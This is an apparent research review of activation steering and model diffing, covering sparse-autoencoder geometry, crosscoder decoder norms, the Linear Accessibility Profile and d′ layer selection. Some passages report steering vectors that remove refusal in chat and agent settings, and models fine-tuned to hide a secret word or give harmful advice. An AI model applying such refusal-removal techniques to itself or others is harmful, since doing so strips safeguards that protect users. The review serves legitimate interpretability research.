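A negative correlation in the table means that crowded features needed less steering. "Responsive" features are those that reached the threshold at some coefficient. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random feature with α* of 3 or less above a random one that needs more, so 0.5 is chance performance.

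| Model, layer and dictionary size | Responsive features | Density, responsive only | Density, all features | Largest cosine, responsive only | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 20, 16,000 | 88 of 100 | −0.288 | −0.206 | −0.299 | 0.610 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 20, 65,000 | 89 of 100 | −0.435 | −0.394 | −0.404 | 0.686 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22, 16,000 | 73 of 100 | −0.512 | −0.222 | −0.425 | 0.736 |
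| Gemma-2-9B, 20, 16,000 | 73 of 75 | −0.546 | −0.523 | −0.490 | 0.822 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 36, 16,000 | 54 of 100 | −0.327 | −0.258 | −0.409 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15, 131,000 | 300 of 300 | −0.188 | −0.188 | −0.266 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 23, 131,000 | 300 of 300 | −0.220 | −0.220 | −0.163 | Not reported |

The correlation has the same sign throughout, but the column for responsive features overstates how well the forecast works, because an analyst who has not yet steered anything cannot know which features to leave out. With all features included, the correlation at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B falls by more than half. Both Llama results come from single runs.

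In Qwen3-8B, the relationship reversed. Across all 113 features, more crowded features tended to need more steering, with a correlation of about +0.28. Among the 98 that responded, the correlation was close to zero. Geometry therefore predicted only whether a feature would respond. The features that did not respond tended to be crowded, so someone applying the rule from Gemma would have favoured the wrong ones. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the Qwen dictionary was trained, including its BatchTopK method, which selects the strongest activations across a batch of text. But the Llama dictionary also used BatchTopK, so that method cannot be the whole explanation.

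The refusal measurements are noisy too, because a keyword search found only 57.5 percent of the refusals that an independent judge identified. Khan and colleagues argue that this probably made the measured correlations weaker than the true ones. That follows only if the missed refusals are unrelated to crowding. If crowded features tend to produce stock phrases such as "I cannot", the search would make them look easier to steer than they are.

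### Why crowding might matter

Khan and colleagues suggest that steering a feature with many close neighbours in decoder space also moves the residual stream along those neighbours' directions. If two unit-length decoder vectors have a cosine of c, a push of α along one also moves the stream by αc along the other. A smaller push should therefore be enough when the neighbours also promote refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, features whose neighbours pointed more towards refusal tended to need less steering, with a correlation of −0.45. The neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of other features.

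Adding αd has the same effect whether the SAE's dictionary contains fifty similar vectors or none, because the SAE's other features do not act inside the steered model. Crowding can therefore only be a sign of something else, such as a region of the stream where the model makes many fine distinctions and later layers respond strongly. A simpler possibility is that the steered feature itself points towards refusal, and its neighbours do too because they are close to it. Comparing α* with each feature's own cosine with the refusal direction would help to separate these explanations.

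*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) provides some evidence that steering can improve without a change in how crowded the decoder vectors are. Adding a penalty on large weights when training an SAE for Pythia-70M raised the share of successful steering attempts from 6.3 to 13.0 percent. The average absolute cosine between the decoder vectors of live features stayed almost the same, at 0.043 and 0.042, but an average over all pairs could miss changes among close neighbours. The improvement in steering is also uncertain, because the 13.0 percent excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE, which had no valid description. Counting those features as failures would lower the rate to 8.0 percent.

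Crowded features may also cause more side effects. In GPT-2, Duan found that they disturbed more downstream features. An analyst who chooses them because they need less steering might therefore cause more side effects, although the weaker push would partly offset this. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work, so neither study measures this trade-off.

### What correlations of this size are good for

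A weak forecast can be useful when it takes almost no compute and there are many candidate features. If crowding and steering cost were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.27, the most crowded 1 percent of features would be about 0.7 standard deviations easier to steer than average. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be 1.3. These estimates assume that the correlation holds across the whole dictionary, but Khan and colleagues measured it only among features they had already selected.

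The forecast is less helpful for choosing a coefficient. In the Gemma-2-9B condition with a correlation of −0.55, a cross-validated regression accounted for 2.5 percent of the variance in log α*, compared with the roughly 30 percent expected if the relationship were approximately linear. Khan and colleagues attribute such low figures to their coarse set of coefficients. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 responsive features in the smaller dictionary needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5. Someone who always started at 3, without looking at the weights, would have been at most one step from the needed coefficient for each of those 87.

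Geometry did compare well with one trial that takes little compute. In the larger Gemma-2-2B dictionary, the change in refusals at a coefficient of 1 correlated with α* at −0.339, weaker than the −0.435 for neighbour density. However, few features have much effect on refusals at that strength. The change at a coefficient of 5 did not significantly predict α* either. This is surprising because the two measurements are so closely related, and it may mean that refusals often rise and then fall as the text degenerates.

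None of these numbers indicates what a steered model will write. Duan's crowding measure uses absolute cosines, and the direct-logit statistics use only the sizes of the entries in Ud, so both are the same for d and −d, even though one vector directly promotes the tokens that the other suppresses. Neighbour density differs between d and −d, but it gives each feature a single value, and the strength needed to produce refusals may be quite different from the strength needed to change the subject or tone.

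The content of steered output can also change with steering strength while the decoder geometry stays fixed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that activates on statements such as a model's reminder that it is an AI. Without steering, 87.5 percent of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. At a strength of 500, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimer, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, no answer contained the disclaimer.

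## Decoder norms and what fine-tuning changed

The length of a single SAE decoder vector often reflects only the conventions of the training run. A crosscoder, which is a dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once, gives each feature one decoder vector per model, and the ratio of their lengths is more promising. Researchers use this ratio to study fine-tuning, usually by comparing a base model, trained only to predict text, with the chat model made from it. If a feature has a long decoder vector in the chat model and a near-zero one in the base model, it is natural to infer that fine-tuning created the feature, and to expect such features to cause much of the difference in behaviour.

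### Two decoder vectors and one activation

Let h(base) and h(chat) be the two models' residual streams at the same layer and token. The crosscoder computes one activation zᵢ for each feature from both states, then uses it to reconstruct both:

h(base) ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ(base) + constant

h(chat) ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ(chat) + constant

Because the two reconstructions share zᵢ, rescaling a feature does not change the ratio of its two decoder lengths. One version of the relative decoder norm is

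Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)].

It is 0 if only the base vector is nonzero, 0.5 if the two are equally long, and 1 if only the chat vector is nonzero.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), using a crosscoder with one million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear clusters by relative decoder norm: those shared by both models, those specific to Sonnet, and those specific to the base model. Each model-specific cluster had between four and five thousand features. The researchers interpreted these as features learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. They called the results preliminary, and most of the model-specific features were not immediately interpretable.

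### How a penalty can produce a zero

Lindsey and colleagues trained their crosscoder to minimise the squared reconstruction errors plus an L1 sparsity penalty:

λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖).

An alternative penalty treats the two decoder vectors as one long vector and penalises its norm, √(‖d(base)‖² + ‖d(chat)‖²). *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports that this version does not produce model-specific features. The three clusters therefore depend on the penalty as well as on the models.

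Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe two ways in which the summed penalty can make a shared concept look specific to the chat model. (The workshop version of the paper was called *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*.)

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a short decoder vector to zero. Suppose a feature fires with activation 1, and the concept it represents has length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. If λ is 0.4, the penalty shortens each decoder vector by 0.2 or until it reaches zero, so the lengths become 0.8 and 0. The relative norm is then 1, even though the base model contains a weak version of the concept. The square-root penalty would shrink the base vector less and less as it got shorter, leaving it with a length of about 0.12.

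The second is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same unit-length vector, on the same texts. One shared feature with activation 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. Two features, one for each model, reconstruct the activations equally well and incur the same penalty, so the training objective does not favor the shared feature. Under the square-root penalty, the shared feature would incur 1.41λ and the pair 2λ.

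Minder and colleagues studied a crosscoder trained with the summed penalty on Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. They found 109 pairs in which a "chat-only" feature and a "base-only" feature had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two features fired mainly on different texts, so fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses a concept without creating a new one.

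BatchTopK training limits the number of active features instead of penalizing the length of their decoder vectors. A pair of duplicate features uses up more of that limit than one shared feature, so training favors shared features. Without the length penalty, nothing pushes a useful base-model decoder vector towards zero.

### Measuring what the norm misses

To detect the two artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For each feature, they find the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits a set of target vectors yₙ, where n runs over recorded tokens:

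β = Σₙ zₙ (d(chat) · yₙ) / (‖d(chat)‖² Σₙ zₙ²).

If the feature is either on or off, and the concept is either absent from the target or present at a fixed strength, β is that strength times the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires.

Each ratio divides the base model's β by the chat model's β. For the error ratio, the target is what remains of the activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. A high error ratio indicates shrinkage, because the base model contains something that the feature should have reconstructed. For the reconstruction ratio, the target is the crosscoder's own reconstruction. If this ratio is high, other features already supply the concept in the base model, as in decoupling. A feature counts as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

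Latent scaling can't be computed from weights alone because it requires recorded activations. Minder and colleagues used activations from 50 million tokens for the Gemma pair. The method also measures only along the chat model's decoder vector, so it could misclassify a concept that the base model represents in a different direction.

The table shows how many features had a relative norm of at least 0.9, meaning the original model's vector was at most a fifth as long as the fine-tuned model's. "False" features are those with a scaling ratio above 0.6.

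| Fine-tuned model | Summed penalty: flagged | False | BatchTopK: flagged | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen-1.5B reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Switching the training objective to BatchTopK cut the number of flagged features by a factor of 24, with the same two Gemma models, the same layer, and about 100 active features per token in both cases. It also made the norm a much better proxy for latent scaling. The absolute correlations between the norm and the two ratios were 0.73 and 0.87.

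The last two rows are less favourable to BatchTopK than Minder and colleagues suggest. The false rate in both rows is zero because no feature reached the cut-off. In the medical comparison, 55 features from the BatchTopK crosscoder still scored below 0.4 on latent scaling, so an analyst relying on the norm cut-off would have missed them.

BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared features. It selects a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. To remove this bias, Minder and colleagues tried selecting features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of features that passed latent scaling.

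### Patching chat features into the base model

Minder and colleagues next tested whether the relative norm picks out features that affect the output. They took the base model's state at layer 13 of 26, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of features S, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

patched state = h(base) + Σ zᵢ dᵢ(chat), summed over the features in S.

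They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token distribution and the chat model's own, using 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. Early tokens are the second to the tenth of each answer, where the two models differ most.

They took the 3,176 chat-only features from the crosscoder with the summed penalty and the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms from the BatchTopK crosscoder. They ranked each set once by norm and once by latent scaling, and compared the top half of each ranking with the bottom half.

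| Crosscoder | Ranked by | Full answers | Early tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Relative norm | Top half clearly better | Divergence down 50% for the top half, 6% for the bottom |
| Summed penalty | Relative norm | Almost no difference | Bottom half better |
| Summed penalty | Latent scaling | Top half better | Top half almost matches BatchTopK's |

Replacing the contributions of the whole dictionary reduced the divergence by 59 percent over full answers and 78 percent on early tokens, with little difference between the crosscoders. On early tokens, the top half of the BatchTopK set achieved nearly two thirds of that reduction with about 2 percent of the dictionary's features. The crosscoder with the summed penalty captured about as much of the difference between the models, but its norms could not be used to find the features responsible.

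The gap between 50 and 6 percent probably overstates how well the norm measures importance. As written, the formula adds a feature's chat contribution without subtracting the base model's version. This hardly matters when the base vector is near zero, but only 134 of the 3,176 BatchTopK features passed the 0.9 cut-off. Features in the bottom half have relatively longer base vectors, so the patch adds more of what the base model already has. They may do badly for that reason, even if they matter to the chat model's behaviour.

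Minder and colleagues also tested two replacements. In the first, they swapped in the chat model's full state only at the template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. This worked as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features, or slightly better. In the second, they kept the base reconstruction and swapped in only the part of the chat state that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over full answers, this reduced the divergence slightly more than replacing the whole dictionary's contributions did, though it was much less effective on early tokens. Much of what distinguishes the chat model in longer text is therefore missing from the features, however one ranks them.

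The patching test also covers large sets of features at their natural activations, which the researchers obtained by running both models. The norm is much less informative about single features. Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese while steering it with each of two refusal features, whose relative norms were 0.936 and 0.918. One made the model call cheese-making too complex and hazardous to explain, while the other made it warn about stereotypes. The norms would not have predicted these different responses, or that the first feature would work at its highest recorded activation while the second would need five times its own maximum.

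### Features that the base model can already use

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied narrow fine-tuning, which changes activations so little that ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the change. They added a term to the training objective that requires the difference between the two decoder vectors to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations. They reserved a fifth of the dictionary for shared features and excluded it from this term.

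They tested ten models fine-tuned to hold false beliefs, hide a secret word, give harmful advice or prefer cats. For each model, they steered with the three non-shared features that had the most extreme relative norms. In most cases, only the top-ranked feature had a systematic effect. By their count, the method found a relevant feature in all ten models, compared with four or five for BatchTopK crosscoders. Their standard for success was fairly loose, though. The count includes the model that prefers cats, where steering on unrelated prompts had weak and inconsistent effects.

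As a check, Kassem and colleagues trained their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means a feature's two decoder vectors have equal length. The result is reassuring, but the test was not demanding, because both sets of decoder vectors were fitted to the same activations.

The steering results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning creates these features, because in several cases steering along the same direction also worked in the base model. One model was fine-tuned on synthetic documents claiming that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model correctly rejected this claim but endorsed it when steered along the top-ranked feature, so its later layers could already respond to that direction. A short base vector is evidence that the base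 model rarely writes along a direction at that layer, but adding the direction could still have an effect.

### When the zero is a design choice

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares unrelated models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Its crosscoder reserves some features for each model and fixes the other model's decoder vectors for those features at zero. On synthetic data where the concepts exclusive to each model were known, it found more of them than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

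To test exclusivity in real models, they trained a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate a feature's decoder vector from one model to the other, and steered both models. A language model then judged how similar the effects were. Reserved features most often received the highest exclusivity score. The comparison group was the 500 features per model with the most extreme norms in a standard BatchTopK crosscoder. Many of these had nearly identical effects in both models, even though the other model's vector was on average only an eighth to a fifth as long. An extreme norm in a BatchTopK crosscoder therefore doesn't guarantee that the two models respond differently. A high exclusivity score isn't conclusive either, because the linear map may have translated the feature badly.

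Every reserved feature has a decoder norm of exactly zero in the other model, but Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of these features captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. The exceptions include one that made Qwen's answers more or less favourable to the Chinese Communist Party's positions and had almost no effect in Llama.

A near-zero decoder norm can come from a sparsity penalty, a real difference in activations, or a constraint the researchers imposed before training. An analyst can't tell which from the norm alone, so they have to know the training objective that produced it before using it to choose which features to steer or patch.

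## Which concepts and layers can be steered

Many steering vectors are differences of means between two sets of recorded activations rather than directions from a trained dictionary. This method gives a separate vector for every layer, but researchers still have to find out which layer to use and whether the concept can be steered at all. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tries to answer both questions before any steering.

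### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa uses prompts whose correct continuation is a single token, such as "Paris is the capital of". After choosing a target answer, Billa computes, at each layer,

d = average of h over prompts with the target answer − average of h over the other prompts,

where h is the stream after that layer. Adding d to prompts with other answers then gives the steering effect, ΔP, which is the change in the target token's probability.

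The forecast uses three measurements per layer, which together make up the Linear Accessibility Profile:

- A_lin is the accuracy of the logit lens. It is the share of prompts for which the correct answer has the highest score in U N(h), out of the whole vocabulary.
- The probe gap is A_mlp − A_lin. Here A_mlp is the accuracy of U N(h + f(h)), where f is a small nonlinear network trained to correct the state so that the right answer comes out on top.
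- The sensitivity λ is the average change in the logits per unit of push, for ten random pushes that are each 1 percent as long as h.

None of these measures can be computed from the weights alone. A_lin uses the model's fixed output weights, but it also needs recorded activations and the correct answer to every prompt. The probe also needs training, and λ needs extra runs through the remaining layers. They save compute by avoiding steering experiments. One ordinary pass per prompt gives A_lin at every layer, which Billa estimates takes about 1/30 of the compute needed to test steering at each layer of a 32-layer model.

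Billa sorts concepts into three regimes. If A_mlp is low, the model does not yet represent the concept and no steering method can work. If A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the model represents the concept nonlinearly and difference-of-means steering fails. If A_lin is high, difference-of-means steering works.

The second regime depends on the probe, which may be unreliable. In Gemma-2-2B, the best geography probe scored 100 percent, although the model answers only 60 percent of those prompts correctly, so the probe probably learned some of the answers during its own training. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) checked similar probes by training a second copy of each on shuffled labels. For the colours of objects, the real probes had the right answer in their top ten 82 to 88 percent of the time, and the copies did at least as well. A high A_mlp is therefore weak evidence that the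 state contains the answer.

### Which concepts respond

Billa first compared concepts from mixed families of prompts, including arithmetic, geography and analogies. A_lin did not significantly predict the steering effect (ρ = 0.18, p = 0.54). These values correspond to only about 14 data points, so the test could have missed a fairly strong relationship. Billa attributed the result to differences in prompt format and in the number of possible answers, and built 25 controlled families to remove those differences. Each family has two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with about 22 items per answer and the same set of templates. Up to 24 of these families gave usable results in each model.

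The table gives Spearman correlations with the largest steering effect at any layer, and the number of families in brackets. The last column uses the target token's score in the vector's vocabulary projection and includes a few of the mixed families.

| Model | Peak A_lin, controlled families | Only families with peak A_lin above 0.1 | Projection of d onto the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) | 0.84 (26) |
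| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) | 0.73 (27) |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) | 0.78 (26) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) | Not reported |
| Llama-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) | Not reported |

The correlations in the first column are high partly because many families have almost no accuracy and almost no steering effect. Without those families, the correlation drops to about 0.5 in two of the five models. Steering is also weak in some of the remaining families. In Gemma-2-2B, it raised the target's probability by at most 0.198 in any controlled family.

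A_lin may not measure what its name suggests. In a balanced family with two answers, a logit lens that always produced "Europe" would score 0.5, and no controlled family in Gemma-2-2B scored above 0.495. These scores may show only that the prompt has led the model to expect the name of a continent, and they don't establish that the hidden state distinguishes Europe from Asia. Billa's transfer results also suggest that A_lin may largely reflect the prompts, because A_lin measured on Gemma predicts steering effects in Llama-8B at 0.88, nearly as well as Llama's own A_lin does. The unsteered model's own accuracy, which can be measured without a lens, could be just as good a predictor.

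### The projection of the steering vector

Once d is available, projecting it onto the vocabulary requires only the weights, so the last column comes closest here to a forecast from a vector and weights alone. Its correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 are good, but lower than A_lin's in all three models. Billa gives more detail for some of the families in Gemma-2-2B.

| Family | Peak A_lin | Rank of the target in the projection | Length of d | ΔP |
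|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 3 | 112.5 | 0.198 |
| Solid / liquid | 0.210 | 1 | 117.2 | 0.146 |
| Mammal / bird | 0.415 | 8 | 57.8 | 0.132 |
| Day / night | 0.131 | 1 | 97.1 | 0.064 |
| Singular / plural | 0.142 | 1 | 38.4 | 0.050 |
| Even / odd | 0.265 | 15,198 | 13.9 | 0.006 |
| Natural / artificial | 0.000 | 220,916 | 2.4 | 0.000 |

Billa attributes the failure of "even / odd" to its projection, which ranks the target token far down the vocabulary. But that vector is also an eighth as long as the one for continents, so it would have been a weak intervention whatever its direction. Across the ten families for which Billa lists these figures, the length of d has a rank correlation of about 0.68 with ΔP, compared with about 0.55 for A_lin. Ten hand-picked families can't settle which is the better predictor, but they do show that the comparison needs vectors of equal length.

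Some individual cases are also unclear because Billa reports different values for them in different places. In the introduction, parity has a peak A_lin of 0.02 and counts as a correct forecast, but in the table of families its peak is 0.265, which makes it an exception. In the discussion, "he / she" counts as a failure with a ΔP of 0.012, but its ΔP in the table is 0.151.

### Why the readout is not additive

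Billa's explanation for these correlations is that the readout is roughly additive. With C(x) = U N(x),

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

If this approximation were accurate, C(d) would be the change in the logits on every prompt. Normalisation makes it inaccurate even when the vector is added after the last layer, because the model divides the vector's contribution by the size of the whole steered stream, while C(d) divides it by the size of d alone. If d is a tenth as long as h and perpendicular to it, the approximation overstates the vector's contribution about tenfold. C(d) is also the same whether d has length 2 or 200. This doesn't affect the ranking of tokens for one vector, but it matters when comparing concepts whose vectors differ in length. The product uₜ · d keeps the length and might be a better static forecast for such comparisons.

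The formula also leaves out how every later layer responds to the intervention, which Jacobian methods try to estimate. This omission is tolerable at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, where one block remains, but less so at layer 13, where twelve remain.

### Are late layers bound to look better?

In the five mixed families, A_lin in Gemma-2-2B was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering effects also appeared late. Across all 130 family-layer combinations, A_lin and the steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.777. Controlling for layer number lowered the correlation to 0.507, and the partial correlation was not significant for geography.

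Some of this agreement follows from layer depth alone. The logit lens becomes more accurate near the output because few layers remain to change the prediction, and the direct effect of steering dominates there for the same reason. Depth also complicates comparisons of sensitivity across layers. On the arithmetic prompts, λ fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, as expected when fewer layers remain to amplify a perturbation.

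Controlling for depth does not fully remove this problem, because the control subtracts a straight-line trend and neither curve is straight. Suppose one quantity is zero up to layer 17 and then grows by one unit per layer, while another is zero up to layer 20 and one after that. Over 26 layers, their partial correlation after controlling for layer number is 0.86, although they share only a late start. Billa's second check shuffles the steering effects across layers, which removes both the late start and any closer match between the curves, so it cannot separate the two.

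Comparing A_lin with the fixed rule of always choosing layer 24 is more informative. The table shows ΔP in Gemma-2-2B at the best layer, at the layer with the highest A_lin, and at layer 24.

| Family | Best layer | Highest A_lin | Always layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Word transformations | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
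| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 |

Choosing the layer by A_lin worked well, but always steering at layer 24 would have matched it in three families and lost 8 and 21 percent of the effect in the other two. The rule in the table also excludes the final layer, where A_lin can fall to nearly zero, as it did on geography in Qwen-1.5B (0.002). Billa attributes such drops to a mismatch in normalisation, but the logit lens at the final layer is by definition the model's own output, so a value near zero there suggests a measurement error, such as normalising twice. In another of Billa's comparisons, which allowed the final layer, the rule chose that layer for geography and obtained 0.1 percent of the best effect.

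The evidence against steering at middle layers is firmer for this kind of prompt. Billa built a vector from prompts about Paris and London and added it to Gemma-2-2B. Adding it at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but adding it at layer 13 did not change the text. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering also worked at a later layer (13 of 16) but not at layer 8.

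None of this affects the correlations between concepts, since each concept there contributes only its peak accuracy and its largest effect.

### Behaviours that respond in the middle of the network

Billa says that difference-of-means steering will have a negligible effect if A_lin stays below 0.05 at every layer. This doesn't hold outside factual prompts with one-word answers.

The first difficulty comes from Billa's own experiment on refusal. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subtracting a refusal vector worked from the middle of the network onwards. To account for this, Billa replaced A_lin with separability, a measure of how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts. But on the factual prompts, a trained classifier separated the groups with over 93 percent accuracy at every layer, including those where steering had no effect, and Billa concluded that this kind of separability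 was uninformative.

Nadaf tests this more directly on 12 tasks (such as naming a country's capital) in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The vectors are again differences of means, this time between prompts with worked examples of the task and prompts without any. Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10 percent, and the logit lens as successful if the correct token was in its top ten more than 10 percent of the time at its best layer.

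Steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Steering alone worked in 10, and the lens alone in only 3. A vector added at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B produced the right capital 88 percent of the time, while the lens never exceeded 5.6 percent. In the instruction-tuned version, steering made the model give a word's first letter correctly 96 percent of the time, compared with 4.7 percent for the lens. The lens's score is below Billa's cut-off even though a top-ten test is easier to pass.

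The gap is partly due to scoring. Nadaf accepted a steered answer if it appeared anywhere in the few tokens generated, but required the lens to predict it as the next token. Because the lens at the last layer gives the model's own prediction, a low score there means that the unsteered model was not about to give the answer, not that the answer was hidden somewhere. The cut-off still fails, because anyone applying it would measure A_lin on unsteered prompts and reject a vector that works.

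The vocabulary projection would have failed too. Even vectors with more than 90 percent accuracy projected to meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aday". Nadaf interprets these vectors as carrying an instruction, such as "name the capital", rather than an answer. This also helps reconcile the two studies. Billa's vector for "Paris" promotes one token and needs little further processing, so it works in late layers. An instruction has to produce a different word for each prompt, so it must be added early enough for later layers to carry it out.

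*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) describes a failure that seems to fit Billa's second regime. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes reasons at length and gets a medical question wrong, even though it usually answers that question correctly. A probe distinguished these errors from correct answers with 81.5 percent accuracy, but none of 29 steering set-ups reliably corrected them. Liu partly attributes the failure to the direction projecting to unrelated tokens, but Nadaf's vectors also project to unrelated tokens and still work. Liu's version of A_lin also differs from the original because it classifies states by their position along the direction and never uses the unembedding.

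### Choosing a layer by separation

For behaviours such as flattery there is often no single correct token, so A_lin has nothing to count. The discriminability index d′, introduced for steering in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), avoids the problem by ignoring the output weights altogether. It takes the activations used to build the vector, projects them onto the vector, and compares the two groups:

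d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²)),

where m₊ and m₋ are the groups' means along the line and s₊ and s₋ their standard deviations. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that d′ predicted how well steering worked across 36 datasets.

A likely reason is that well-separated groups give a better estimate of the concept's direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) used a similar signal-to-noise ratio, which correlated with steering success at 0.69 to 0.82 in six models. In synthetic data with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction.

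*Predictable Steering* (Hundia, Agrawal et al., ICML 2026 workshop) used d′ to choose the layer for five multiple-choice tests of behaviour in Gemma-2-9B-IT. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal et al., 2026) extended the work to three models. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83 percent of the best layer's improvement, using 5 steered runs instead of 110. Trying the top three layers and keeping the best recovered 97 percent with 15 runs. Ranking layers by d′ also worked for written answers when the researchers built the vectors by averaging over whole responses.

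In one of these results, which bears directly on Billa's claim, steering at layer 21 of 42 raised the share of short-sighted choices from 24 to 98 percent. The short-sighted option was labeled "A" as often as "B", so a vector that only promoted one letter could not have done much better than 50 percent. Later layers must have combined the vector's effect with the content of the options. A vector can therefore steer well from the middle of the network without pointing at the answer token.

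It is less clear how much d′ improves on a sensible default layer. Hundia and colleagues searched only layers 10 to 31, because earlier work had found weak steering elsewhere, and they compared the layer d′ chose with the best layer but not with a fixed one. Billa's factual prompts were separable at layers where steering failed, so d′ might choose a poor layer for them. Even in Hundia and colleagues' tests, d′ did less well on hallucination. In Gemma, the layer it chose reached 72 percent, compared with 96 percent for the best layer.

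The group also tested whether an answer's position along the line shows that steering worked on a given prompt. In multiple choice, position identified successful steering almost perfectly for the three behaviours with high d′, but close to chance for the other two. Because the position comes from the finished output, it can only be used to check results afterwards. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) likewise predicts success from hidden states that steering has already altered.

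Another geometric forecast requires one steering experiment. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) assumes that a behaviour responds only to the component of the added vector along the difference of means. The effect of steering along any other direction is then proportional to the steering strength times that direction's cosine with the difference of means. Using one measurement of the difference of means' effect, along with measurements of each direction's side effects, the formula gave predictions that correlated with the measured effects across 14 directions at 0.91 to 1.00 in all six cases. Directions from trained probes had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, which explains why a direction that classifies well can steer weakly.

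### The same vector in a chat and in an agent

A layer and strength that work in conversation may not suit a model using tools. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) built refusal vectors from chat prompts and applied them in chat and in a multi-turn agent setup with dummy tools. For each setting, Pinto fitted a curve of response against steering strength and located its midpoint.

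| Model and aim | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | +21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | −1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, remove refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | −64% |
| OLMo-2-7B, remove refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | −31% |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |

The weights, vector and layer are the same in both columns, so no quantity computed from them alone can predict the change. The norm of the residual stream doesn't predict it either. The norm was 9 to 14 percent smaller in the agent setting in all five cases that Pinto checked, which makes a given steering vector relatively stronger. That would lower the midpoint everywhere, but Llama's rose.

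The rise in Llama is the least certain of the large changes, because its confidence interval includes zero when Pinto excludes doses beyond the range judged reliable. The chat prompt also included an instruction to comply, which the agent prompt lacked, so the agent format may not have caused the whole shift.

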